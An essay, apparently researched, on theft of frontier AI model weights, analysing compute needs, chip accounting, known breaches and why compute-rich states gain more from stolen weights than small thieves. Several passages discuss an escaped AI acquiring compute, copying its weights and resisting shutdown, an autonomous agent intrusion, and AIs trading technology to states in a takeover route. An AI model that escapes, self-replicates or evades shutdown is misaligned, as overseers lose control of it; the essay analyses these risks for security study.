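# Frontier AI Model Weights Stolen by States and Firms with Large Compute

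## What model weights are and what it takes to run them

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them to what the user types. Each weight sets how strongly one unit of the model's neural network affects another. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes, and practically everything the model learns is stored in them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and the company that trained it cannot stop them and may not know they are running it.

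That makes the weights of the leading ("frontier") models an obvious target for criminals, competitors and intelligence services. But running the weights requires specialised chips, usually in large data centres, and a thief cannot copy chips the way he can copy files. How much a theft matters therefore depends a good deal on how many chips the thief already has. Some of the likelier thieves, states and very large technology firms, have many.

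### A file of about a terabyte

The size of the file is the number of weights times the storage each one takes. Developers of the leading closed models mostly don't disclose the number of weights, but large published models give a rough idea. Kimi K2, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion. At eight bits (one byte) per weight, a trillion weights take up one terabyte. Sixteen bits per weight would double that, and four bits would halve it with some loss of accuracy. A closed frontier model could well be several times larger, so a terabyte is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

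An ordinary portable drive holds a terabyte, and a connection of one gigabit per second transfers that much in a little over two hours. Getting access to the weights may be very hard, but copying them after that costs almost nothing. By contrast, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis guided by more than 100 experts. That cost includes data, salaries, failed experiments and months of computing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls the weights the end product of the whole investment.

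The weights file does not contain the training data, the training code or the know-how of the people who designed the model, so a thief who can run the model may still be unable to build its successor. It also does not contain the product around the model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters on inputs and outputs. A thief has to rebuild the useful parts of such a product but has little use for the filters.

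### Training, fine-tuning and serving

Developers use computing power ("compute") on models in three different ways, and the amounts differ so much that the phrase "the compute a model needs" is misleading without a stated purpose.

Training a model from scratch takes the most computing power, and someone who steals the weights avoids it. Bengio and colleagues describe its main stage, pre-training, as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Running a hundred thousand H100s, the Nvidia chip the industry relied on most in 2023 and 2024, for three months uses more than 200 million chip-hours. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* gives the H100 a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the chips sustain 40% of that peak, a reasonable guess for a well-run cluster, the whole run performs about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The chips also have to exchange results constantly,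 so in practice they need very fast networks and mostly have to sit close together.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples to change its behaviour or add a skill. It can cost little. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, on reasoning generated by a related model, R1. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that is 5,000 chip-hours, or roughly one forty-thousandth of the training run above. Teaching a model to reason better by reinforcement learning, where the algorithm rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, takes far more compute, and at the top end developers can spend a sizeable fraction of the original training budget on it. Recent gains in capability have come increasingly from work after pre-training, so an ambitious thief would care about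 this more compute-intensive kind of fine-tuning.

Serving a model, or inference, means running it once it is finished. The minimum hardware depends on memory. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte model needs at least thirteen of them. H100s normally come in servers of eight, so the practical minimum is two servers. Their sixteen chips hold 1.28 terabytes, which leaves some room for the working memory that each ongoing conversation uses. Public price listings in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates chip sales, work out to about $35,000 per chip for a complete H100 server. Two servers would then cost about $560,000, and a thief could rent them for much less.

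So a small company can afford to run one copy of a frontier model. But the cost of serving the model grows with the amount of work it does, so the holder can always use more chips, whereas a training run eventually finishes. Separate copies don't need a fast link between them, so the holder can spread them over many buildings and over chips that would make a poor training cluster.

With more chips, a model can produce better answers as well as more of them. Reasoning systems work through a problem in explicit intermediate steps before they reply, and Bengio and colleagues report that using extra compute this way has brought large gains in mathematics, software and science. Two holders of identical weights may therefore get different performance on hard problems if one has the compute to run the model for longer on each problem.

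### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

Owners have different kinds of chips, so their stocks are usually compared in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, calculates this figure by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's peak, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million H100e when the database launched.

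Epoch AI itself calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it is based on specifications on paper. Depending on the imperfection, an estimate of what someone could do with stolen weights may be too high or too low.

A count in H100 equivalents (H100e) does not measure memory capacity. Nvidia's H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Eight H200s score about the same in H100e as eight H100s, but only the H200s can hold a one-terabyte model.

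Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, is also left out, though it often limits how fast a model can be served. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the chips must read the weights they use for every token. Each H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so sixteen can read a one-terabyte file about 54 times a second. If the model uses all its weights for every token, a single conversation therefore cannot run faster than about 54 tokens per second. The arithmetic units of the same sixteen chips could in principle manage some 16,000 tokens per second (at two operations per weight per token). Operators close most of this gap by batching, in which the chips read the weights once and apply them to hundreds of conversations together. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which changes these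 numbers but not the need to balance memory reads against arithmetic.

The H20 shows how much this can distort a comparison. Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market, with performance heavily reduced to comply with American export rules. By Nvidia's specifications, it has only about 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed, but it has 96 gigabytes of memory and slightly more bandwidth than the H100. A hundred H20s therefore count as about fifteen H100e. They would be very poor for training a frontier model, but much better for serving a stolen copy than that figure suggests.

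Software support, however, can make a stolen model harder to run on some chips than on others. The H100 has the deepest software support of any AI chip, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. A thief whose chips differ from the victim's would have to adapt the model to them, and may never reach the speeds on the specification sheet. I tentatively think this handicap is smaller for serving than for training, since getting one known model to run well is a narrower job than supporting months of experiments.

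### Open-weight, released and internal models

A thief's gain also depends on how much access outsiders already had. If a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did with R1 and Meta with Llama 4, the model is open-weight and there is nothing to steal. The developer cannot recall such a model, and users can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. Open-weight models matter here mainly as a baseline, because the gain from a theft is the difference between the stolen model and the best one the thief could have downloaded for free or built.

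Customers of a released closed model, such as Claude or GPT-5, send requests over the internet, while the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. Outsiders can pay to use the model, test how good it is, and distil it, which means training their own model on its answers. A thief who had the weights could run the model without the developer's fees, usage limits or monitoring, and without the risk of losing an account. The thief could also fine-tune it in any way they liked.

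An internal model is one that its developer uses but has not released. In 2025, OpenAI had an experimental one that solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level. Nobody outside the company can rent or distil a model like that, so a thief would gain abilities it could not have bought. Outsiders would also find its theft the hardest to assess, since they may not know what the model can do or even that it exists.

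### The public record on theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although intruders had broken into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email. This still appears to be true of frontier developers in early December 2026, but it needs qualifying for developers below the frontier.

Fireworks AI is an American company that trains and runs models for more than 10,000 customers, including the coding firm Cursor. In early October 2026, intruders used stolen internal credentials to get into customer accounts. Later that month, a breach at an outside cloud provider opened a way into the company's development machines. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that for a limited set of accounts the damage extended to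 "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), on the Chinese site DoNews, describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights. Someone may well hold stolen weights, but they would be from customers' half-trained models, which fall far short of a frontier developer's best system.

The intruders do not seem to have come for weights. They had no chips of their own and wanted to use somebody else's. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes a financially motivated criminal group that ran its own unauthorised workload on the development machines, and 杨 reports that the group's business was stealing access to AI models and reselling it.

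Another breach hit Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, in July 2026. An autonomous AI agent carried out the entire intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agent reached internal datasets and credentials, but it does not mention stolen weights.

The accusations against firms that do own many chips concern distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a September warning in which three American agencies accused six China-based AI companies of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. Distillation requires only the models' answers, so the weights never leave the developer's servers. If the agencies are right, even firms with their own data centres strongly want American capabilities. The alleged distillation would also be weak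 evidence that those firms did not have the weights at the time, since firms with the weights would have less reason to distil.

None of this comes close to proving that no frontier model has been stolen. Copying a file leaves the original in place, an intelligence service would keep a successful theft secret, and a developer that discovered the theft might tell only its own government.

Suppose a criminal group and a state obtain the same stolen one-terabyte file of model weights on the same day. The group rents sixteen H100s and runs one copy of the model. The state already has hundreds of thousands of chips, along with the power and engineers to use them. Neither gained any chips from the theft. How much more can the state do with the file, and for how long?

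## Why small thieves stay marginal and a state need not

The criminal group starts with sixteen rented H100s, but it need not stop there. It could put the model to work, spend the earnings on more servers and start more copies. An AI that escaped from its developer could in principle do the same without human partners. A common argument holds that neither would get very far:

1. What a population of AI systems can do grows with the compute it runs on.
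2. Thieves and escaped models get only a sliver of the world's compute.
3. Those who hold the rest run models at least as good, and use them to compete with the thief and to police it.
4. So the sliver stays a sliver.

A thief or escaped AI that fits this description is a marginal replicator. Its copies may keep running for years, but they are a negligible share of all the AI in use. The argument is fairly good for small thieves, but its second premise is false from the first day if the thief is a state with large data centres.

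### Where the argument comes from

The step from the third premise to the conclusion relies on an idea about competition between AIs with different goals. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) supposed that for any strategy an AI with the wrong goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. This influence is "flexible", meaning that its holder can later use it for whatever purpose they choose.

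The name comes from game theory. In a game like noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a guaranteed win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. The proof shows that the first player has a good strategy without anyone having to watch and copy an opponent. Christiano's version has the same form, and it implies that influence stays roughly in proportion to what each side starts with. If everyone else starts with 9,999 times the thief's resources and has equally good models, they could carry out any plan the thief has on a much larger scale.

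The definition compares groups that already have similar resources and does not explain how anyone gets compute, so premise 2 needs separate support. The definition is also an assumption. Christiano told a critic, Wei Dai, that he had pictured it as something to assume for the purpose of an argument. Wei Dai objected that an AI that defers to people will inherit their mistakes, and that some strategies may be too subtle for people to understand and copy. These objections matter less for theft than for escape, because a human thief has the same limitations as a human defender. Christiano worried that people might hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seemed a good idea at the time, which would make premise 2 false without any hacking.

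The work on acquiring compute concerns escaped AI more than theft. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an analysis of rogue replication in 2024, and two later papers draw on it to describe what an escaped model would have to do. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), on whether governments could still restrain AI development, describes systems that might acquire computing resources, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds making money to fund the operation, and installing and maintaining the copies. A legitimate operator has to do most of this too, but it can sign contracts in its own name and nobody is trying to shut it down.

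An escaped frontier model may also need much more hardware than the smaller models that have copied themselves in experiments, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026).

### How a small thief gets stuck

Suppose the world has 20 million H100e and a thief has 2,000, or 0.01% of the total. These are round numbers for illustration, and 2,000 is generous for a criminal group. At the earlier prices, that many would cost about $70 million to buy or $35 million a year to rent. To reach 10% of the total, the thief's stock would have to grow about 1,100 times relative to everyone else's, which is slightly more than ten doublings. Everyone else is also buying chips.

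A thief would struggle to fund ten doublings through honest work. If the developer already sells the stolen model, the thief has to compete with the same model running in larger, cheaper data centres. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he describes as hastily written, doubts that even Russia could match OpenAI's prices, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. A thief that barely covers its costs can't buy more hardware. An unreleased model would earn more, since nobody else would be selling anything like it, but Banerjee expects the victim to release its best model and undercut the thief.

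Crime might bring in more money. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies AI risk, points out in Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* that North Korea steals money around the world for revenue, with hacking abilities he calls puny beside those of the United States or China. But a thief that stole a billion dollars and spent it all on H100 servers would get about 28,600 chips, or 0.14% of the total. It would also need a seller, a building and a power supply, any of which could expose it. Because giant server farms are limited in number and identifiable, as Shulman observes, a thief becomes easier to find as it grows.

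Police would find it much harder to eliminate a small thief than to keep one small. Barnett thinks that if someone covertly copies a dangerous model that fits on an unmonitored cluster, preventing its use could become effectively impossible. There are many such clusters, and some cloud providers rent out eight-chip servers and hardly check who the customer is. If this argument is right, small operations will survive but stay small.

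A small share of the world's AI can also do a great deal of harm. Shulman argues that creating a pandemic organism depends more on scientific skill and less on physical equipment than older bioweapons programmes did, since those needed munitions to spread anthrax over large areas. A group with a few servers might have all the AI labour it could use for such a project. The marginal replicator argument is about who ends up with economic and military influence, so it gives little reason to worry less about attacks of this kind.

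### Starting with a tenth of the chips

A state that has the same file and holds 10% of the 20 million chips has 2 million chips, a thousand times as many as the small thief. It already has the chips that the small thief would have to earn or steal the money for over ten doublings. It also doesn't have to hide from the police, because it controls them.

Premise 1 makes the theft more valuable to this state than to a small thief. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for how states should handle advanced AI, expect national power to depend on both how capable AI systems are and how many chips they can run on. Before the theft, the state was running a worse model on its many chips. Afterwards, it can run the stolen model on every compatible chip it has. The small thief gets the same model but can run it on only 2,000 chips.

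Under the strategy-stealing assumption, groups with equally good AI keep influence in proportion to their resources. A state with a tenth of the compute should then be able to keep roughly a tenth of the influence that compute brings. Its weaker models prevented this before the theft, but the stolen model removes that handicap for as long as it stays close to the best. Anyone who uses the assumption to dismiss small thieves therefore has to accept that a large one will keep its share of influence.

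Premise 3 also becomes weaker, but it doesn't fail completely, because the other holders of compute may still have models as good or better, particularly if the thief took an old one. But competition restrains a state less than it restrains a criminal group. A criminal group that loses money on every hour of work soon has to stop, while a government can pay for its AI out of taxes, keep foreign services out of its market and run the model for purposes that earn nothing.

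Policing differs even more between small thieves and great powers. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep chips and weights away from "rogue actors" (terrorists and small pariah states). For rival great powers, they rely on deterrence, in which each side knows the other could sabotage an AI project it found threatening, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Such sabotage could badly hurt a compute-rich thief, since large data centres are hard to hide. But unlike seizing a criminal's servers, it risks retaliation.

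The two sides may also differ in what they are willing to do. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, lists ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. For instance, one side may refuse to lie, cheat or steal, or may have to protect something fragile, such as human bodies. A developer's refusal to do such things could favour a thief. Bengio and colleagues note that people who misuse stolen weights escape the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push developers to deploy models safely. A state could have thousands of copies search for ways into foreign networks while the company that trained the model refuses such requests from its customers. The company's own government might have fewer scruples than the company, so the difference between the two countries could be small. The need to protect something fragile matters less between states,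 since both have populations to protect, whereas an escaped AI has none.

### Cases near the boundary

A thief with many chips may still not be compute-rich, because someone else may be able to switch the chips off or punish the thief for using them. Four cases show where this matters.

**Some states have skilled hackers but few chips.** North Korea is the obvious example, and Banerjee's remarks put Russia nearer to this group than to the compute-rich one. Premise 2 holds for such a state, so the stolen model won't transform its economy. But the state is harder to shut down than a criminal group, because no foreign police force can enter and remove its servers. It can also reserve the model for the work it values most. Banerjee suggests mass surveillance and weapons development as uses for a model without its safeguards. Monitoring a whole population could take a lot of compute, but helping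 a few hundred weapons engineers would take much less. The state's share of the world's AI compute remains marginal, but it may be more dangerous than that share suggests.

**A large firm with chips and no intelligence service.** Suppose the firm has 200,000 chips, or 1% of the total. Copying stolen weights costs almost nothing, but serving them takes chips and electricity. This firm has both, so premise 2 fails for it. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, warns that a competitor could reuse, fine-tune or serve stolen weights at negligible marginal cost and so eliminate the original provider's advantage entirely. The warning applies mainly to firms that already have chips and electricity, and even then the victim would keep some advantage because it still has its customers and its next model.

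The policing half of premise 3 constrains the firm. If it sold access to the model, the victim could test whether the model was its own. Banerjee describes one method, in which the developer trains the model to give a hidden response to a secret phrase and later types the phrase into the suspect service. In a country whose courts would act on the evidence, the firm would have to keep the model for internal work such as programming and research, and hope that no employee talked. A government that protected the firm would remove most of this risk. Lacking an intelligence service reduces the firm's chance of getting the weights more than it limits what the firm could do with them, and the firm might still get them from an insider or a seller.

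A thief who rents cloud capacity can run as many copies as an owner of the same number of chips, for as long as the provider allows it. A careful thief could spread 2,000 rented chips over many accounts and providers. Renting 1% of the world's chips would cost about $3.5 billion a year, and a customer of that size can hardly stay anonymous. The provider, or the government it answers to, can cut the customer off within hours. Partly for this reason, Barnett wants governments to steer small buyers towards cloud access and away from buying chips, which would keep the hardware in large data centres that are easier to track. Rented chips count towards a thief's compute only if the provider will keep supplying them after learning what they are for. A state may be able to rely on this if it rents from a friendly country, but not if it rents from the victim's allies.

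A theft by a small thief can still matter if the thief sells the weights to a state or firm with large compute. Banerjee thinks other countries might pay $100 million or more for frontier weights, though he doubts the weights are worth much if the best free models are only a few months behind. At $100 million, selling the weights could easily be more profitable than running them, since the proceeds would buy the 2,000 chips in the earlier example and leave $30 million. He also assumes that only countries in the race to build human-level AI would buy. Those countries are likely to be the ones with large data centres, so a sale would tend to move the weights to the buyers who can do the most with them.

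The seller keeps the file and can sell it again. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading beyond a limited group, but that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. An escaped AI could make a similar bargain for itself. In one of the routes to an AI takeover that Shulman describes to Patel, AIs offer technology and other advantages to countries that cooperate with them. Premise 2 is therefore reassuring only if it is true of the original thief and everyone else who might end up with the weights.

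### A tenth against nine tenths

The obvious objection is that a state with 10% of the compute faces opponents with nine times as much, whose models are at least as good as the stolen one. If both sides want the same thing, such as the largest share of the world economy, the state should lose. The strategy-stealing assumption implies that it would get a tenth of the influence, which may not help it much if the other side can make the rules.

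This is a strong objection when the majority acts together, but the other 90% of compute belongs to competing firms and several governments, and most of it is serving paying customers. If its owners devoted a twentieth of their chips to opposing the state, they would be using 4.5% of the world's compute, slightly less than the 5% the state would have if it committed half of its own chips. The majority could commit far more in an emergency, and Barnett notes that most AI chips are in American data centres, so a single government could in principle direct more than the thief has. But that government would have to notice the danger, agree to act and take the chips away from their present users, and the thief could get a lot done in the meantime.

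Some contests also favour the attacker, because a defender has to protect many weak points and an attacker needs only one of them. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the "many-to-one" problem. Suppose a defender has fixed 99% of the weaknesses in its systems. An attacker that has enough compute for one attempt, at a weakness picked at random, gets in 1% of the time. An attacker with a thousand times the compute can make a thousand independent attempts and is almost certain to get in at least once, even though the defender may have more compute than either attacker.

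The example leaves out much of what a defender can do with AI, such as finding weaknesses first, watching for failed attempts and limiting the damage from a successful one. But Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that well-behaved AIs would often fail to stop bad ones, partly because attack is easier than defence and partly because people would not trust the defending AIs enough to let them do what was needed. His subject is AI that nobody controls, but both problems would also arise in defending against a state. How much they matter depends on the field. Software owners can repair a flaw within days of finding it, while a population may need months to get a vaccine. If attacks need little enough compute, even a thief with 0.01% of the chips could do great damage, which would also weaken the case for ignoring small thieves.

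The state may also have aims that don't require beating anyone, such as watching its own citizens, speeding up its weapons laboratories or automating its ministries. If 2 million chips supply enough AI labour for any of these, the 18 million elsewhere make little difference. A criminal group might also have enough chips for a modest aim, but the police could interrupt it at any time.

Within its own territory, the state decides who may inspect or disconnect the chips. Barnett thinks the world could use diplomatic and economic pressure, or the threat of force, to manage a small number of states that refused to let others track their AI hardware. But if those states had enough untracked chips, the whole tracking effort could become infeasible. He also warns that leaders may be unwilling to commit to force. A majority that wants to stop a state from running stolen weights on 2 million chips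 would have to be prepared to cripple that state's data centres and accept retaliation.

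## Capability transfer and compute transfer

The theft gave the state's 2 million chips a better model to run and added no chips. Two definitions make the difference exact.

A **capability transfer** happens when an actor gains a better model than any it already had or could have downloaded as open weights. A **compute transfer** happens when an actor gains chips or the use of them. Stealing weights is a capability transfer if the model is good enough, but it is never by itself a compute transfer.

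Compute transfers also happen without a change of model. In spring 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the price at up to $15 billion a year. The deal let Anthropic run many more copies of Claude but did not improve the model itself. The intruders who ran their own workload on Fireworks AI's machines also got a small, illegal compute transfer. The owner of the chips can end either arrangement, but nobody can take back a copied file.

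Using a closed model through its public interface transfers both capability and compute, because the answers come from the developer's chips. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Chinese developers who distil American models this way spare their own limited compute. Someone who steals the weights has to supply the chips for every answer.

### Counting copies

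The number of copies an actor can run depends on three quantities:

N = uC/c

N is the number of copies running at once, and C is the actor's compute in H100e. u is the share of that compute used for serving rather than for training and experiments, and c is the compute each running copy uses. A copy here means one conversation or task in progress. Many copies share one set of weights in memory, so c can be far smaller than the sixteen H100s needed to hold a one-terabyte model.

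Suppose that u is 0.5 and c is 0.5 H100e for everyone, and that a state and a gang steal the same developer's model.

| Actor | Compute (H100e) | Copies, before and after | Model before | Model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Frontier model | Frontier model |
| State | 400,000 | 400,000 | Weaker model | Frontier model |
| Gang | 500 | 500 | Open-weight model | Frontier model |

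These numbers are invented, but u = 0.5 is realistic for a large developer. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

The value of c is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models how fast Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, could serve Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion weights. Together the chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on the length of the input. If each copy writes 35 tokens a second and the chips amount to 8 million H100e, c is about 0.01 for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and about 0.6 for requests with 128,000, which is more like an agent working through a large body of code. A closed frontier model may be bigger than Kimi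 K2.6 and need more compute to run.

When two actors run the same model on similar work, c cancels out of the comparison, so the state has 800 times as many copies as the gang whether c is 0.5 or 0.05. This assumes that their chips are equally good at serving. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to serve AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute in H100e had grown 2.6-fold. Two actors with the same C can therefore have quite different N if one has newer chips.

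Scale also improves efficiency, but only up to a point. In Epoch AI's model of short requests, a rack of 72 GB200s becomes more efficient as it handles more conversations at once, up to about 870. Such a rack provides roughly 180 H100e of compute, so even the gang could get most of the benefit of scale.

The number of model copies running also differs from the number of human workers they can match. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with the 480,000 H100e it then used for serving. The calculation divides the tokens GPT-5 could produce in a day, about 19 trillion, by the tokens that a day of human work would take. Basing the tokens per workday on the speed of human thought gives 80 million workers. Basing them on the tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that METR had timed with people gives between 2.4 and 24 million. The combined estimate is 7 million,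 with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that the model can do, and a theft changes which tasks the thief's models can do.

### Why the same file is worth more to whoever has more chips

Suppose a copy of the old model does work worth $10 a day and a copy of the stolen one does work worth $15. The state gains $5 a day on each of 400,000 copies, or $2 million a day. The gang gains $2,500. In general the gain from a theft is the number of copies times the improvement per copy:

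gain = (uC/c) × (new value per copy − old value per copy)

Weights and compute are complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other more valuable. An extra chip is worth more to a state after it steals a model's weights, because the chip then runs a better model.

If the state already had a better model than the gang, it gains less per copy. But it has 800 times as many copies, so the gang gains more overall only if its gain per copy is more than 800 times the state's. A shortage of useful work is a more serious complication. If the state has only 50,000 jobs worth giving to an AI, 350,000 of its 400,000 copies add nothing.

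A state with enough chips might not need the better model, because it can run more copies of a worse one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examines this possibility for AI research. The standard economic model of research adds up effort, which, as Tadepalli points out, implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead treats research as a range of tasks that depend on one another. An AI model's capability is the share of these tasks it can do, and its efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of compute.

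Let α be the share of tasks the AI can do, L the number of human researchers, and X the amount of AI labour, measured in researcher-equivalents. The parameter σ describes how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. The most research the lab can do is then

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

for α up to X/(L+X). Above that share, the lab has too little AI labour to cover all the tasks the AI could do, people take some of them back, and R is just L + X. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61. With that value, the formula gives these outputs, as multiples of what the human researchers could do alone:

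| AI labour per human researcher | Model can do 50% of tasks | Model can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 |

A lab in the middle row gains almost nothing from ten times as much AI labour if it keeps its old model, because people still have to do the half of the tasks that the model can't. Stealing the better model raises the lab's output more than twelvefold. A lab in the top row gains nothing from the same theft, because it has no spare compute for the newly automated tasks.

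The shares of 50% and 90% are made up, and Tadepalli leaves out the compute that research needs for experiments and training. The top row also understates how much a stolen model could help small thieves with unusual aims, because in the formula people can do every task, just slowly, while a gang may want something that none of its members can do.

### Cancelling a training run

A thief that was about to train its own frontier model can cancel the run and use the chips to serve the stolen model instead. This raises u and leaves C unchanged.

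Stealing a model's weights saves the thief the compute for the final training run, which is only a minority of what developers spend on research and development compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared three companies. The runs that produced released models accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. Most of the rest went on work such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

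In the example, the state uses 200,000 H100e for research and development. If it frees 9.6% to 22.6% of that, it can run another 38,000 to 90,000 copies, or 10% to 23% more. A different calculation gives a similar answer, because a run on 100,000 H100s for three months would occupy a quarter of the state's chips for a quarter of the year, or about 6% of its annual chip-hours.

The theft also spares the thief the experiments that led to the stolen model, which cost the victim more than the final run. If the state gave up model development, it could use all its chips to run the stolen model and double the number of copies to 800,000. It would then struggle to build a successor, because the weights don't come with the know-how used to produce them. Banerjee sees a possible exception if the developer trained the model on internal documents, because the thief might then extract the secrets by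 asking the model.

Existing followers don't seem to skip the experiments either, although they can learn from what the leaders publish and release. Epoch AI observes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Three companies are too few to settle how much a follower could save, but a state that wants to keep developing models should probably expect to save closer to 10% than 100%.

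Stealing the weights saves the gang no compute, because it had no training run to cancel. A run that takes 100,000 chips three months would take the gang's 500 chips about fifty years.

### Models that cost less to run, and models that cost more

A stolen model can also lower c. If it does the same work as the thief's old model with a third of the compute, the thief can run three times as many copies, just as if it had three times as many chips.

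Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured what it cost to run models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models offering the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of the drop came from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, neither of which a thief gains by stealing weights. To remove these effects, the researchers adjusted for falling hardware prices and looked only at open models, which sell at thin margins because anyone can serve them. The remaining drop, about a factor of 3 a year, came from better algorithms.

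If the stolen model is a year ahead of the state's own in efficiency, the state could run 1.2 million copies at its old level of quality instead of 400,000. A six-month lead would allow about 700,000.

Some of this efficiency comes from extra training compute. A developer can train a smaller model on more data than would be optimal if it only wanted the best model for its training budget. As Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains, the result is as good as a larger model but cheaper to run. A thief gets the lower running costs after the victim has paid for the extra training.

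But a thief would usually want the best model available, and the best models are getting more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. If the stolen model had a c of 1.5, the state could run only 133,000 copies, a third as many as before, and the gang could run only 167. The state could use the stolen model for hard problems and keep the old one for routine work.

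A thief that mostly wants cheap AI labour may be able to use open models instead of stealing weights. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025, open models dominated the cheap and mid-range parts of the market on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Closed models led mainly where the error rate was lowest. Stealing weights therefore adds most at the top end of the market, where running copies also takes the most compute.

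Some of the victim's efficiency also comes from its serving system. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total throughput by 1.6 to 2 times. The draft model is a separate set of weights, so a thief that took only the main model would have to train another draft model or do without one.

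### Teaching smaller models

A developer can use a strong model to train a weaker one that costs less to run. According to CNAS, the strong model can write training examples, supply worked reasoning for the weaker model to imitate, remove errors from existing data, or grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A thief with the weights can use all four methods and also see the strong model's full reasoning, which many American developers hide from their customers.

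If distillation works well, it could greatly increase N. Suppose the stolen model uses 0.5 H100e per copy and is distilled into a small one that uses 0.05. If the small model can take over 80% of the work, the average falls to 0.14, and the state's 400,000 copies become about 1.4 million. Both the 80% and the tenfold reduction in compute per copy are guesses. CNAS says that nobody has measured the gains from distillation precisely. Measuring them for a large model would require training it twice, with and without the strong model's output, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

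Producing the training examples takes much less compute than using them widely. DeepSeek's R1 trained on an estimated 6.4 billion tokens in the stage where it imitated good solutions. At 35 tokens a second per copy, the state could generate that many tokens in about eight minutes, and the gang could in about four days. A set a hundred times larger would take the state half a day and the gang more than a year. Thieves with few chips can therefore do some of this training, especially if they start from an open model, and the resulting model takes less compute to run on those chips.

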